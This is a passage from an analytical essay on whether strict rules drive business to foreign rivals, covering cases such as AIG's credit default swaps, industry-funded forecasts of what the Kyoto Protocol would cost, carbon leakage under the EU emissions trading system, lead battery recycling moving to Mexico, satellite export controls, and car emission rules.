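AIG's London unit sold *credit default swaps*, in which the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller promises to cover the loss if a loan or bond defaults. These swaps closely resemble insurance, but the deregulation of 2000 kept state insurance regulators from supervising them, according to the official inquiry, as reported by Insurance Journal (2011).

At its peak in 2007, the AIG unit had sold protection on $527 billion of debt. More than 70% of this business helped banks, mainly European ones, get around the safety rules that applied to them. A bank that bought this protection could treat its loans as safer and hold less capital against them. AIG's ruinous losses came from a different part of the business, which had guaranteed bundles of American mortgages.

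When rating agencies downgraded AIG in September 2008, its contracts required it to hand over tens of billions of dollars as security, and it could not borrow the money. The American government committed about $180 billion to save it, or $600 for every American. Of the first $90 billion, $60 billion passed through AIG to other financial companies. The Treasury later reported that the government had recovered all its money and made a profit of about $23 billion. But taxpayers had carried the risk for a private company, and nobody compensated them for their losses in the recession.

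British rules were only part of the problem. AIG had also picked a weak American supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. In August 2008 that office told the New York Federal Reserve it was "generally comfortable" with AIG's supply of cash, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry. Risk.net's *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms* reports that the office told critics its oversight of AIG's trading unit was limited because nobody regulated credit derivatives. London gained the trading business while American taxpayers bore the risk of the losses. A country that competes through light rules has little reason to worry about harm that falls elsewhere. Deregulation in the United States did not bring AIG's trading back from London either.

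The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis was avoidable and that letting firms choose their regulators had led to "a race to the weakest supervisor". These were American companies choosing among American agencies, so the finding is evidence about competition between regulators, not about foreign rivals. The December 2011 report by Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) on the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland, which taxpayers had rescued for about £45 billion, bears more directly on the competitiveness argument. It described sustained political pressure on the FSA to be "light touch" and mindful of London's competitive position. The FSA had an interest in sharing the blame, but ministers had said the same things in public.

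### Whether other causes mattered more

Defenders of derivatives reply that bad mortgages caused the crisis. Kohlhagen (2010) argued that credit default swaps had "absolutely no role whatsoever" in causing it, and even that they delayed it, because AIG sold $80 billion of protection on mortgage securities between March 2005 and the autumn of 2006. But if AIG's protection did delay the crisis, it was by making investors willing to buy more mortgage securities, which would have kept bad lending going for longer.

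A milder version of the reply is much stronger. The Commission called the collapse of the housing bubble the spark, and said that derivatives magnified the losses. Four of its ten members dissented. Peter Wallison blamed government housing policy for lowering lending standards, and the other three stressed that Europe had suffered a similar crisis under different laws. This is a good objection to blaming American deregulation for everything, but it does not show that the decision not to regulate derivatives was harmless. According to Gensler, Europe had not regulated them either, so comparing the two cannot show what regulation would have done.

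The decision to leave derivatives alone could have done more harm than good even if other causes of the crisis mattered far more. Suppose it kept $10 billion a year of business in the United States for eight years, or $80 billion in all. If the crisis cost the American economy $5 trillion, the harm would exceed that benefit once the decision accounted for more than 1.6% of the cost. These sums are only illustrations, but a plausible loss of trading business is small next to the cost of a financial crisis. It is much less certain that the CFTC would have prevented AIG's losses, because Born had only asked questions and her agency might have struggled to control trades in London.

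After 2008, governments dealt with the objection about foreign rivals much as they had with CFCs, by agreeing on common rules. The large economies in the G20 promised to put standardised derivatives through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. By July 2010, Japan had passed its law, the European Commission was drafting one and the US Congress was about to pass its own.

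### The argument returns

After the crisis, Parliament removed the requirement that British regulators consider competitiveness. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 brought back a stronger version, giving Britain's two main financial regulators a secondary objective of supporting the economy's growth and international competitiveness. They may pursue it only where this is compatible with their main duties, such as keeping banks sound. A regulator therefore cannot lawfully sacrifice safety for competitiveness, but it has to judge how much safety is enough, and the new objective can influence that judgment.

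The current dispute is over the last part of the Basel standards, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators completed that part in 2017. The European Union applied most of it in January 2025 but postponed the rules on banks' trading until January 2027. Britain moved its start date from January 2026 to January 2027, citing uncertainty about American timing as well as competitiveness and growth. American regulators proposed in 2023 to raise large banks' capital requirements by about 16%, suggested a smaller increase after the banks fiercely opposed the plan, and then started again. At the start of 2026 they still had no final rule, and they had just loosened a separate limit on how much the largest banks can borrow.

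Each time a government delays the Basel rules, it gives the others a reason to wait. The Montreal Protocol prevented this by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it, but the Basel agreement has no similar penalty for countries that are late.

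## Fossil fuels: the Kyoto Protocol and carbon prices

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years but eventually limited their use of CFCs. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty negotiated in December 1997, limited greenhouse gas emissions only in industrial countries. The United States was to cut its average emissions for 2008 to 2012 to 7% below their 1990 level. China, India, Mexico and South Korea had no binding limits, and the treaty did not restrict trade with countries that stayed outside it. Opponents correctly said that it would bind Americans and leave their competitors free.

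### The campaign against the treaty

In the months before the Kyoto conference, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and other industry groups launched a $13 million campaign. Its advertisements said that the treaty was "not global", would not work and would "raise the cost of just about everything", according to *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021), a history of the industry's economic consultants. Franta has since worked as an expert for climate lawsuits, so he has a stake in the dispute.

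The Senate had already taken up the same point. On 25 July 1997 it voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit emissions in industrial countries without also limiting them in developing countries over the same period. It was not binding, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. President Bill Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate. President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, citing its cost and its exemption of China and India.

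Hagel took his cost figures from a study that the API had paid Charles River Associates, a consulting firm, to do. He told the Senate that holding emissions at 1990 levels would reduce economic growth by 1% a year, rising to 3%. He probably mistook a forecast of lost output for a forecast of slower annual growth. In a newspaper advertisement, Mobil reported the forecast losses as $105 billion of output in 2010 and $460 billion in 2030, roughly 1% and 2–3% of the economy's likely size in those years. An economy that is 1% smaller after thirteen years has lost less than a tenth of a percentage point of growth a year. Losing a full point every year would make it about 12% smaller.

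The job forecasts varied just as much. The National Association of Manufacturers cited Charles River Associates when it told senators that a treaty would eliminate 250,000 jobs. A year later, Senator Mike Enzi cited the same firm as forecasting a loss of 3.1 million. The figures may refer to different versions of the treaty, but voters who heard them had no way of knowing that.

**The industry's own consultants forecast that exempt countries would also lose, rather than gain at America's expense.** In a 1996 study of a stricter treaty, they estimated that rich countries would lose 3.5% of their output and developing countries about half as much, because rich customers would buy fewer of their exports. Mobil repeated the point in its advertisement. A Chinese steel mill could still take orders from an American one, even if China as a whole became poorer.

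If every country had adopted the same limits, an American steel mill would no longer have been at a disadvantage, but an oil company would have sold less oil everywhere. In 1996 Lee Raymond, the head of Exxon and chairman of the API, called climate treaties and policies "the greatest long-term threat to our industry." A global treaty would have made that threat worse. The complaint that Kyoto was not global was useful to the oil industry whether or not anyone in it wanted a global treaty, though much of American manufacturing had a better reason to make it.

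### How the commissioned models produced high costs

David Montgomery, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford wrote the 1997 study for the API. They began with a forecast that emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030 if governments did nothing. They then calculated how much countries would have to cut from that forecast each year to return emissions to their 1990 level by 2010 and keep them there. They assumed that most of the cuts would come from people using less energy, not from switching to cleaner sources, and calculated how far energy prices would have to rise to make people do so.

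This assumption makes a large difference. Suppose a country would burn 160 units of fossil fuel without a treaty but may burn only 100 with one, and that people use about 4% less energy when its price rises by 10%. If the whole cut has to come from people using less energy as the price rises, energy must become 3.2 times as expensive. Now suppose a clean source is available at 1.5 times the original price of fossil fuel. The price of energy cannot rise above that level, because buyers would switch to the clean source. They would use about 136 units of energy, 100 from fossil fuel and 36 from the clean source.

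The three economists included a clean energy source, but assumed that it would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in a more optimistic version. At either price, nobody in the example would buy it. They arrived at a carbon price of $200–350 a ton in 2010 and $430–580 a ton in 2030, and used those figures to calculate the losses of output, jobs and trade.

The United States never joined the treaty, so the forecast can't be compared with actual costs. But its baseline for American emissions turned out to be too high. By 2023, carbon dioxide emissions from energy were more than a tenth below their 1997 level, without any national carbon price. A deep recession, cheap shale gas, cheaper wind and solar power, and other regulations all contributed. Few people foresaw this decline in 1997, but because of it, the treaty would have required smaller additional cuts than those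 in the model.

The economists also put no value on avoiding global warming or on cleaner air. This did not inflate their cost estimate, but it meant that their results could not show whether the treaty was worth having. Twenty years later, Bernstein told Franta that the models could compare two ways of making the same cut in emissions but could not weigh costs against benefits. "I think it served the API's purpose," he said. He also believed that the API knew in advance that the models would show a cost. By then he had come to regret how others used his work, but he had no obvious reason to invent this.

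The American Petroleum Institute (API) made stronger claims about the cost of cutting emissions than its consultants did. Montgomery, of Charles River Associates, concluded in 1991 that cutting emissions by 20% would require a tax of $200 a ton and reduce national output by 1.7% by 2020. William O'Keefe, the API's executive vice president, told New York Times readers that just holding emissions steady could require the same tax, and that output could fall by 2% in the late 1990s. He called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" and did not mention that the API had paid for its study.

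### The modellers' defence

In a column for the Chestertown Spy, a local news site, Montgomery responded to an earlier article that had made similar charges. He wrote that he had never denied the scientific basis for concern about the climate, and that his 1991 study had recommended a carbon or gasoline tax as a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy standards. Other economists had reviewed his group's models at a Stanford forum. Bernstein similarly told Franta that their work resembled that of other groups, including one at MIT. Fossil fuel companies helped fund both the MIT group and the Stanford forum, however. A critic writing in Grist called Montgomery a respected economist who often published in peer-reviewed journals, but said his group's analyses were consistently pessimistic.

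Montgomery's best argument concerns a forecast that the treaty would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure. Janet Yellen, then Clinton's chief economic adviser, had assumed that Americans could meet much of their target by buying permits from other countries. If cutting a ton of emissions costs $200 at home and a permit costs $20 abroad, the total cost depends mostly on how many permits a country may buy. Montgomery accepted that Yellen's analysis was consistent with her assumptions, but warned that costs could be at least ten times higher if the treaty allowed less trading than she assumed.

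That was a fair warning, and the rules were still unsettled when he gave it, but Yellen's assumption proved closer to the truth. Countries that stayed in the treaty could buy credits for emission cuts in developing countries, and by the end of 2012 these cost less than €1 a tonne. American buyers would have pushed the price up, but probably not anywhere near $200.

He was less persuasive on clean energy. He wrote that he had been right to expect it to stay uncompetitive, and cited a government forecast that wind and solar power would still cost more than gas in 2022. By then, new wind and solar plants often produced electricity at or below the cost of new gas plants, although this comparison leaves out the cost of backup for calm and cloudy days.

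Montgomery also said that he had not ignored any benefits of Kyoto, because it had none. He quoted a climate scientist who said that the treaty's influence on the climate would be "undetectable for many decades". Its effect would have been small, since it covered only some countries for five years. But a small cut should also cost little. If avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $20 and prevents $50 of damage, it is worth doing even if the effect on the climate is too small to detect. It matters more whether the treaty would have led to larger cuts by more countries, which a model of American costs cannot predict.

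### What the opponents got right

China's emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012 and passed those of the United States in about 2006. As its opponents had said, a treaty that left China out could not have stopped global warming.

Very little of this growth can have been leakage caused by the Kyoto Protocol, because the United States never joined it. China burned more coal because it was building cities, power stations and factories. Some of those factories replaced American ones. The United States lost about a third of its manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2010 through automation, recession and Chinese imports, although Kyoto did not limit its emissions. If it had ratified the treaty in 1998, its industries would almost certainly have blamed the treaty for those losses, and the timing would have made that claim plausible.

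Accepting Kyoto limits may have cost countries some trade. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) describes two studies by Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr that compared trade between countries with and without limits. They found that accepting a limit reduced a country's exports by 14% and raised the carbon content of its imports from countries without limits by 8%. The effects were greatest in industries such as metals and paper.

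These effects are large and favour the competitiveness argument, but they are hard to isolate. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before most rich countries ratified Kyoto, and its exports would have surged even without the protocol.

The objection that Kyoto exempted developing countries applied much less to its successor, the Paris Agreement of 2015. Almost every country, including China, set itself a target under the agreement, though these targets are not binding as Kyoto's were. President Trump still cited high costs when he announced in 2017 that the United States would leave. He used a forecast of 6.5 million lost jobs by 2040 from a report by Montgomery, Bernstein and others for the American Council for Capital Formation, which had also opposed Kyoto.

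### A carbon price in Europe

The closest real-world test of a unilateral carbon limit is the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. It caps the combined emissions of about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Each site must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can buy and sell permits, so the market sets the price of a permit.

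For years most manufacturers got most of their permits free. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year and a permit for one tonne costs €10. Buying every permit would cost the plant €1 million, but if it receives 90,000 free, it pays only €100,000. It would lose the free permits if it closed, which gives the owner a reason to stay. The plant can still make money by polluting less, because it can sell the permits it doesn't use.

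The EU gave out these permits partly because industry warned that factories would leave. *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk* (Martin, Muûls and colleagues, 2014) tested that warning through telephone interviews with managers at 761 manufacturing firms in six countries between August and November 2009. Of these firms, 446 belonged to the trading system. Interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would force the firm to move production elsewhere or close, and scored each conversation from 1, for no harm, to 5, for complete closure. A score of 3 meant that the firm expected to move at least 10% of its production or jobs. The managers did not know their answers were being scored.

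The average score was 1.87, and 2.14 among firms in the trading system. Managers in glass, fuels, and iron and steel were more worried than others, but even in those industries the average firm did not expect to close down and leave. The low scores are more convincing because managers had some reason to exaggerate, since the EU was still deciding who would get free permits. But the scores reflect expectations, and few managers in 2009 could have expected the prices that came later.

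The EU's rules for free permits did not closely match industries' risk of losing business to foreign rivals. An industry qualified if carbon costs exceeded 5% of the value it added and trade with countries outside the EU exceeded 10% of its market, or if either figure exceeded 30%. Many industries that emitted little qualified because they traded a lot. Martin and colleagues calculated that qualifying industries produced about 85% of the emissions in their sample, while another study put the share at 77%.

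Martin and colleagues argue that free permits should go to firms whose decision to leave depends on them. Permits are wasted on a firm that has a 30% chance of leaving whatever it receives, but they do some good if they lower another firm's chance from 10% to 2%. They estimate that giving out the same number of permits in this way would have cut the expected job losses by more than half. In an earlier working paper, they put the overpayment under the EU's rules at €6.7 billion a year, a figure they left out of the published abstract.

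### Whether trade and factories moved

Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, studied actual trade rather than managers' expectations. They measured trade by value and by the carbon emitted in making the goods. If the carbon price had driven production abroad, Europe should have imported more of the goods whose costs it raised most. Using four measures of how strict the policy was, they found no evidence of such leakage in either net trade or trade between pairs of countries. In preliminary results for a conference, Naegele and Zaklan reported that carbon costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, so the most exposed industries differed enough from the rest for a large effect to show up.

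Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied multinational companies, which should find it easiest to move production because they already have factories elsewhere. They used the emissions that 1,122 companies reported by region between 2007 and 2014. The trading system covered 261 of these companies, and the rest served as a comparison.

They mainly looked at Europe's share of each company's emissions. If a company emits 60 tonnes in Europe and 40 elsewhere, and moves 10 tonnes' worth of production abroad, its European share falls from 60% to 50%. They found no such shift caused by the carbon price, even in industries that the European Commission considered most at risk. They could rule out leakage above 14% from a company's European operations to its operations elsewhere. Regulated companies cut emissions outside Europe too, perhaps because they used the same cleaner technology everywhere.

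This is good evidence that companies did not relocate to escape the carbon price, but it covers only half of the competitiveness argument. A study of changes inside companies cannot detect emissions that move from one company to another, as happens when a German steelmaker loses customers to a Chinese one. The trade data do cover such losses, so the two studies are more convincing together.

Some evidence suggests that carbon pricing shifted business abroad. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Italian companies in the trading system increased production at their foreign subsidiaries, and that some German ones invested more abroad. In Germany the effect came from a small group of firms with little heavy equipment to move. Regulated French manufacturers, however, cut emissions by 8–12% compared with unregulated ones, without losing jobs or output. So the early carbon price probably moved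 a little investment, mostly by firms that could move easily, but it did not drive industry abroad on a large scale.

### Higher prices and the border charge

All of this evidence comes from years when the carbon price was low. It stayed below €10 a tonne for most of 2012 to 2017, passed €50 in 2021 and briefly reached €100 in early 2023. Making a tonne of steel in a blast furnace emits about two tonnes of carbon dioxide. A carbon price of €8 therefore adds €16 to the cost of a tonne of steel that might sell for €650, while a price of €80 adds €160, about a quarter of the selling price. Few steelmakers could absorb that if foreign rivals paid nothing. So the early studies cannot show that a high carbon price without free permits would be harmless.

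Events since 2021 have not settled the question, partly because steelmakers still received most of their permits free and partly because gas prices rose at the same time. Burning enough gas to produce a megawatt-hour of heat emits about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of €80 a tonne adds €16 to the cost of that heat. The gas cost about €20 in the years before 2021 and averaged more than €100 in 2022. For a gas-burning factory that closed that year, high gas prices had added far more to costs than the carbon price had. This comparison doesn't apply to cement and steel, whose emissions come largely from limestone and coal.

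The EU has responded to the risk with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. During a trial period, importers only had to report emissions. The charge applies to goods imported since January 2026, but importers do not start buying the certificates to pay for it until February 2027. The price of the certificates follows the European carbon price, and importers can deduct any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. The EU is withdrawing free permits from the same industries in stages until 2034 and raising the charge to match.

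In principle this removes the disadvantage inside Europe. If Turkish and German mills both emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel, both will eventually pay €160 for each tonne they sell in Germany. The policy also gives Turkey a reason to adopt its own carbon price, because Turkey could then collect the money itself.

But the charge leaves some gaps. European exporters get no refund of their carbon costs when they sell to Brazil, whereas the American tax on CFCs included a refund for exports. The charge applies to imported steel but not to most foreign products made from it, so a European maker of washing machines could pay more for steel than its foreign competitors. Foreign producers could also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, which would reduce what they pay without reducing emissions. It is too early to measure how much these gaps matter.

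### What oil companies told investors

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing when it proves false. A company that exaggerates to a regulator usually faces no penalty, but shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. In 1970 Ford warned of ruin from clean-air rules while reassuring its investors. In *How Cheap Is Corporate Talk?*, Coleman (2017) examined whether companies do this systematically.

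He chose the Renewable Fuel Standard, a US rule that requires oil companies to blend ethanol and other plant-based fuels into the fuel they sell. The dispute was about cost and harm to the companies, not foreign rivals. But every version of the competitiveness argument starts with a claim about cost, and the same comparison could be made for any company that reports to investors, including an AI developer.

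The Environmental Protection Agency sets the required amounts each year and invites comments. Coleman found 36 public companies that commented between 2010 and 2013. Sixteen, mostly oil companies, opposed higher requirements, and twenty supported them. They had filed 56 comments, and he paired each one with the company's next annual report to investors. A coder sorted every relevant statement into 59 categories, such as a warning that the rule would raise production costs, and counted each category only once per document so that repetition would not raise a company's total. This produced 739 statements, of which 218 predicted how the rule would affect the company itself.

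Thirteen of the sixteen opponents named more harms in their comments to the regulator than in their filings to investors. Coleman's *Two Audiences, Two Stories*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the averages at about three harms per comment and less than one per investor filing. Shell warned the regulator of "severe economic harm", but all it told investors about the rule was that such policies were helping the market for biofuels, which it also produced.

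Annual reports may leave less room for this kind of detail, but that cannot explain the whole difference, because the companies that supported the rule mentioned slightly more effects to investors than to the regulator. Only one person coded the statements, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted them the same way.

Wong (2017), a Securities and Exchange Commission lawyer writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Puffery or Promises* that counting positive and negative statements cannot show that any one of them was false. Companies have to tell investors what is important to the business as a whole, so a harm that matters to one refinery may be too small to mention. Two statements that sound contradictory can also both be true. A rule may raise a company's costs by 37% and still improve its competitive position if its competitors' costs rise by more.

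Wong agrees that a regulator may give less weight to a company's gloomy comments if the company tells its investors something more cheerful, since the regulator does not have to prove fraud. But some of the gloomy comments about the fuel standard were right. Most cars could not run on fuel with more than 10% ethanol, and Americans were buying less gasoline than Congress had expected. The law also required 500 million gallons of fuel from woody plants and crop waste in 2012, but producers made none. For 2014, the agency itself proposed cutting the total requirement from 18.15 billion gallons to 15.21 billion, partly because the market could not absorb that much ethanol.

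## Three industries in which foreign rivals did gain

American battery recyclers, satellite makers and carmakers all lost business to foreign producers after the government tightened a rule on their industry. The rule was probably the main cause of the loss in battery recycling and one of several causes in satellites, but it had little to do with the success of Japanese cars.

### Small lead smelters in the 1980s

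A car battery is mostly lead and acid. Recyclers break it open, melt down the lead in a plant called a secondary smelter, and sell most of it to makers of new batteries. The smelters give off lead dust, which can damage children's brains even in small amounts.

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. It gave smelters five years to comply and expected many of them to rebuild their plants. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, reports that the price of lead fell sharply after 1979 and did not recover until late in the 1980s. Many small, independent smelters could not afford to meet both OSHA's rule and the EPA's pollution rules, and left the industry.

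Some of the closed smelters might have survived the rules if lead had stayed expensive. Some of their work also went to other American smelters, which could then run closer to full capacity. By 1995 the American industry was smaller but, according to the study, the most productive in the world.

Most of the surviving smelters did not meet the new limit. In 1994 the lead in the air at most plants still exceeded even the old limit of 200 micrograms, and companies relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing to protect workers. Workers did have much less lead in their blood than before. Companies had spent at most $20 million on equipment, while OSHA had forecast $150 million (both in 1992 prices). **The rule cost less than predicted partly because companies did not fully comply with it.** The Office of Technology Assessment thought that many more smelters would have closed if they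 had spent what OSHA forecast.

### Battery recycling moves to Mexico

The EPA's *National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Lead*, published in November 2008, cut the limit for lead in outdoor air from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15, while Mexico's limit stayed at 1.5. The Association of Battery Recyclers had warned that a tighter limit would "threaten the continuing viability of the industry", according to the Center for Effective Government's *Industry Pressuring EPA to Weaken Lead Rule*. The EPA could not consider this, because the law requires it to set such limits on health grounds alone.

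In *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (2022), Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen tested whether the new limit pushed the work into Mexico. They first checked whether it had lowered lead levels in the United States, using air monitors within two miles of plants that emitted lead. Lead fell by 0.24 micrograms more in places where the air had exceeded the new limit than in places where it had not, a difference equal to 44% of the earlier level in the places over the limit.

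Exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly constant from 2005 to 2008, then quadrupled between January 2009, when the limit took effect, and the end of 2014. A statistical test found a sudden change in the trend between May and August 2009. In Mexico, the value added by battery recyclers grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, while similar metal industries shrank by about 2%. In the previous five years, the recyclers had grown more slowly than those industries.

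To measure the effect on health, Tanaka and colleagues compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of a Mexican recycling plant with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. They compared births in the same hospital and year, so a general decline in a hospital's care could not explain the result. After 2009, the share of babies weighing less than 2.5 kilograms rose by two percentage points near the plants, from 9.5%. In the government hospitals that serve the poorest mothers, it rose by 4.8 points, from 12.8%. The researchers found no clear effect in private or other public hospitals.

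These effects are large compared with those in an earlier American study of new industrial plants, which found an increase of only 0.2 points among mothers living within a mile. Battery recyclers give off far more lead than most factories, which may explain the difference. But nobody was systematically measuring lead in the air outside Mexico City, so the researchers could not confirm that it had risen near the plants.

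The Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which the United States, Canada and Mexico set up alongside their trade agreement, attributes most of the increase in exports to one American company, Johnson Controls (*Hazardous Trade?*, 2013). The company bought a smelter near Monterrey in 2004, began sending American batteries there, and opened a second smelter nearby in 2011. That year, the two plants received 74% of the used batteries that the United States exported to Mexico. Net exports to Canada also more than tripled between 2004 and 2011, although Ontario and Quebec had strict rules on lead. In the New York Times, Rosenthal (2011) had blamed the new American limit, but the commission said it could not tell what was driving the trade without data on each plant's costs.

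The later study makes a stronger case for blaming the rule. If Johnson Controls had only been carrying out a plan from 2004, exports should have grown steadily from then on, but they were flat for four years and rose sharply within months of the new limit. The company may have wanted to expand in Mexico anyway, and the rule gave it a reason to do so faster.

The recyclers' association was therefore right that business would leave but wrong that the industry would not survive. American battery recyclers produced 13% less lead in 2014 than in 2007, and five of the fifteen plants closed. But Johnson Controls opened a plant in South Carolina, which it had announced five months after the limit took effect. An American company kept much of the work that moved abroad, so American workers lost more than American shareholders did.

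### Satellites as munitions

In March 1999 the United States began to control exports of commercial satellites as if they were weapons. Congress had moved responsibility for them from the Commerce Department to the State Department, which applies the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), after accusations that American satellite makers had helped China improve its rockets.

This was a security control, not a safety rule, because it restricted sales to foreigners and did nothing to make satellites safer. But satellites, like advanced AI, matter to military power, and the case shows how foreign companies respond when one country restricts a strategic technology that others can also make.

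The control also applied to American parts inside foreign products. A European company that used a controlled American component needed American permission to sell the finished satellite to another country or launch it on a Chinese rocket. It could avoid the delay and the risk of refusal by buying the component elsewhere.

The industry warned about this early. Via Satellite (2000) reported that European companies were already looking for suppliers inside the European Union, and that small American component makers would suffer. The Space Enterprise Council, a group within the US Chamber of Commerce, warned in SpaceNews that licensing delays would lead to lost contracts and a declining share of the world market.

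The warning about suppliers came true. The French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite in 2002, according to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, built one for the Indonesian company Indosat so that a Chinese rocket could launch it in 2009. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at the parts supplier Com Dev said the company used to buy a lot of American material but had cut back because of "unacceptable" licensing delays.

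It is harder to say how many satellite sales the Americans lost because of the control. A report quoted by CSIS put their share of the world market at 63% in 1996–98 and 41% in 2002–05. The Satellite Industry Association claimed a much faster fall, from a ten-year average of 75% to 45% in 2000 alone, according to Flight International. But that fall amounts to only about nine satellites. American companies won 13 orders that year and European companies won 16, and a 75% share of those 29 orders would have been about 22.

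The State Department blamed stronger competitors and technical faults in American satellites as well as the rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*. The euro also lost more than a quarter of its value against the dollar between January 1999 and autumn 2000, which made European satellites cheaper. Alcatel did not market a satellite without American parts until 2002, so such satellites cannot explain the decline in 2000, though licensing delays might explain some of it.

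A narrower estimate in The Space Review comes from conversations with satellite executives. They thought that customers outside China had avoided American makers in about three to six contracts since 1999. Together with lost sales in China, this cost the Americans between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. The Chinese sales are the clearest loss, because American companies could not sell there at all while Thales Alenia could. Alcatel's share of the market roughly doubled between 1998 and 2004, from 10% to more than 20%. **The control was probably a real cause of the American decline, but not the only one.**

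The government eased the control in 2014, according to the industry website New Space Economy, but still barred sales to China. By then Thales Alenia had given up its ITAR-free satellites. The company told SpaceNews that the State Department was trying to bring even nuts and bolts under the arms rules, which made it hard to build a satellite that American officials could not claim to control.

William Reinsch, a former export official who by then led a trade lobby, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the market share was "permanently lost". That may be true of some customers for large communications satellites, but the United States kept its lead in space. The American company SpaceX builds its own satellites and now operates more than half of all working satellites.

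These figures don't account for the control's purpose. If it denied China useful help with rockets and satellites, it may have been worth a few billion dollars in lost sales. But David Garner, a retired Air Force officer who helped draft the law, told a satellite industry conference in 2007, "We didn't get it right," according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*.

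### Ford, Honda and the Clean Air Act

The 1970 Clean Air Act required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by 90% by 1975. Iacocca had warned that the bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". But Coleman points out that Iacocca and Henry Ford II were much calmer in Ford's annual report, dated 10 March 1971. They told shareholders they had "no doubt" that the industry would keep growing, and said it had grown even in countries where government policies made owning a car several times as expensive. Seven weeks later, they gave Nixon a much gloomier message.

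Ford published the annual report after the Act had become law, and its managers could hardly have written to shareholders in these terms if they had really expected to stop making cars in 1975. The report does not show that Ford was insincere about foreign rivals, however, because the world's car industry could grow while Ford lost customers to Toyota.

Production did not stop, and American factories built more than nine million cars in 1977. But the EPA postponed the 1975 deadline by a year, and further delays pushed the full standards back to the 1980 and 1981 models, so Iacocca's warning was never fully tested.

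Honda showed that a carmaker could meet the original standard. In 1972 it announced the CVCC engine, which had a small extra chamber beside each cylinder. A spark lit a fuel-rich mixture in the small chamber, and the flame then spread to a much thinner mixture in the cylinder. The fuel burned more completely, so the car could meet the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter to clean its exhaust. To show that the design also worked in larger cars, Honda adapted the V8 engine of a Chevrolet Impala, and the modified car met the limits in EPA tests. Ford licensed the technology in 1973.

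Japanese carmakers' share of American car sales rose from about 4% in 1970 to 9% in 1975, 12% in 1978 and 21% in 1980. But imported cars had to meet the same emission standards, so the Act did not bind American carmakers alone in the American market. Volkswagen, the largest foreign seller in 1970, lost more than half its American sales by 1976 under those standards.

Fuel prices fit the timing better. Japanese companies gained nine percentage points of market share in the two years after 1978, more than in the previous eight years. Gasoline prices nearly doubled in those two years, after the revolution in Iran, and Japanese companies specialised in small cars that used little fuel. Emission limits also tightened for 1980 models, but the tighter limits applied to every carmaker.

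Japanese cars were also more reliable and cheaper to make. Estimates from the early 1980s commonly put the Japanese cost advantage on a small car at about $1,500 after shipping. If emission equipment had cost Ford $100 more per car than it cost Toyota, that would have explained only one-fifteenth of the gap.

Ford could have made a better argument about fuel economy. Early emission controls made large American engines burn more fuel just before the 1973 oil embargo made fuel expensive, and small Japanese cars were less affected. But catalytic converters let engineers recover much of the lost fuel economy in 1975 models, several years before the biggest Japanese gains. American companies may have lost a few sales in the early 1970s because of the Clean Air Act, but it cannot explain most of the sales they lost.

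### What made a loss likely

Of these industries, only battery recycling closely fits the competitiveness argument against a safety rule. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that industries with high pollution-control costs are usually hard to move, but that battery recycling is an exception because trucks can easily carry both used batteries and recycled lead across a border.

Recyclers also had little room to absorb a new cost. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new air limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants, or about $9 per tonne of lead. That is a small fraction of the price of lead, around $2,000 a tonne, but it can be a much larger share of a recycler's profit. If a recycler spends $1,940 on used batteries, fuel and wages for each tonne it sells, it makes a profit of $60. A cost of $9 would take 15% of that profit, and an old plant that needs $40 of improvements per tonne would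 lose two-thirds of it. The recycler cannot simply charge more, because battery makers can buy lead from other countries.

The $9.6 million may also have been too low. When the EPA tightened a related standard for smelters in 2012, it expected annual costs of up to $13.4 million, while Johnson Controls estimated a total of $600 million. Spread over twenty years at 7% interest, the company's figure comes to about $57 million a year, more than four times the EPA's. But Johnson Controls was raising its battery prices by 8% at the time and blaming the cost of regulation, so it had a reason to quote a high number.

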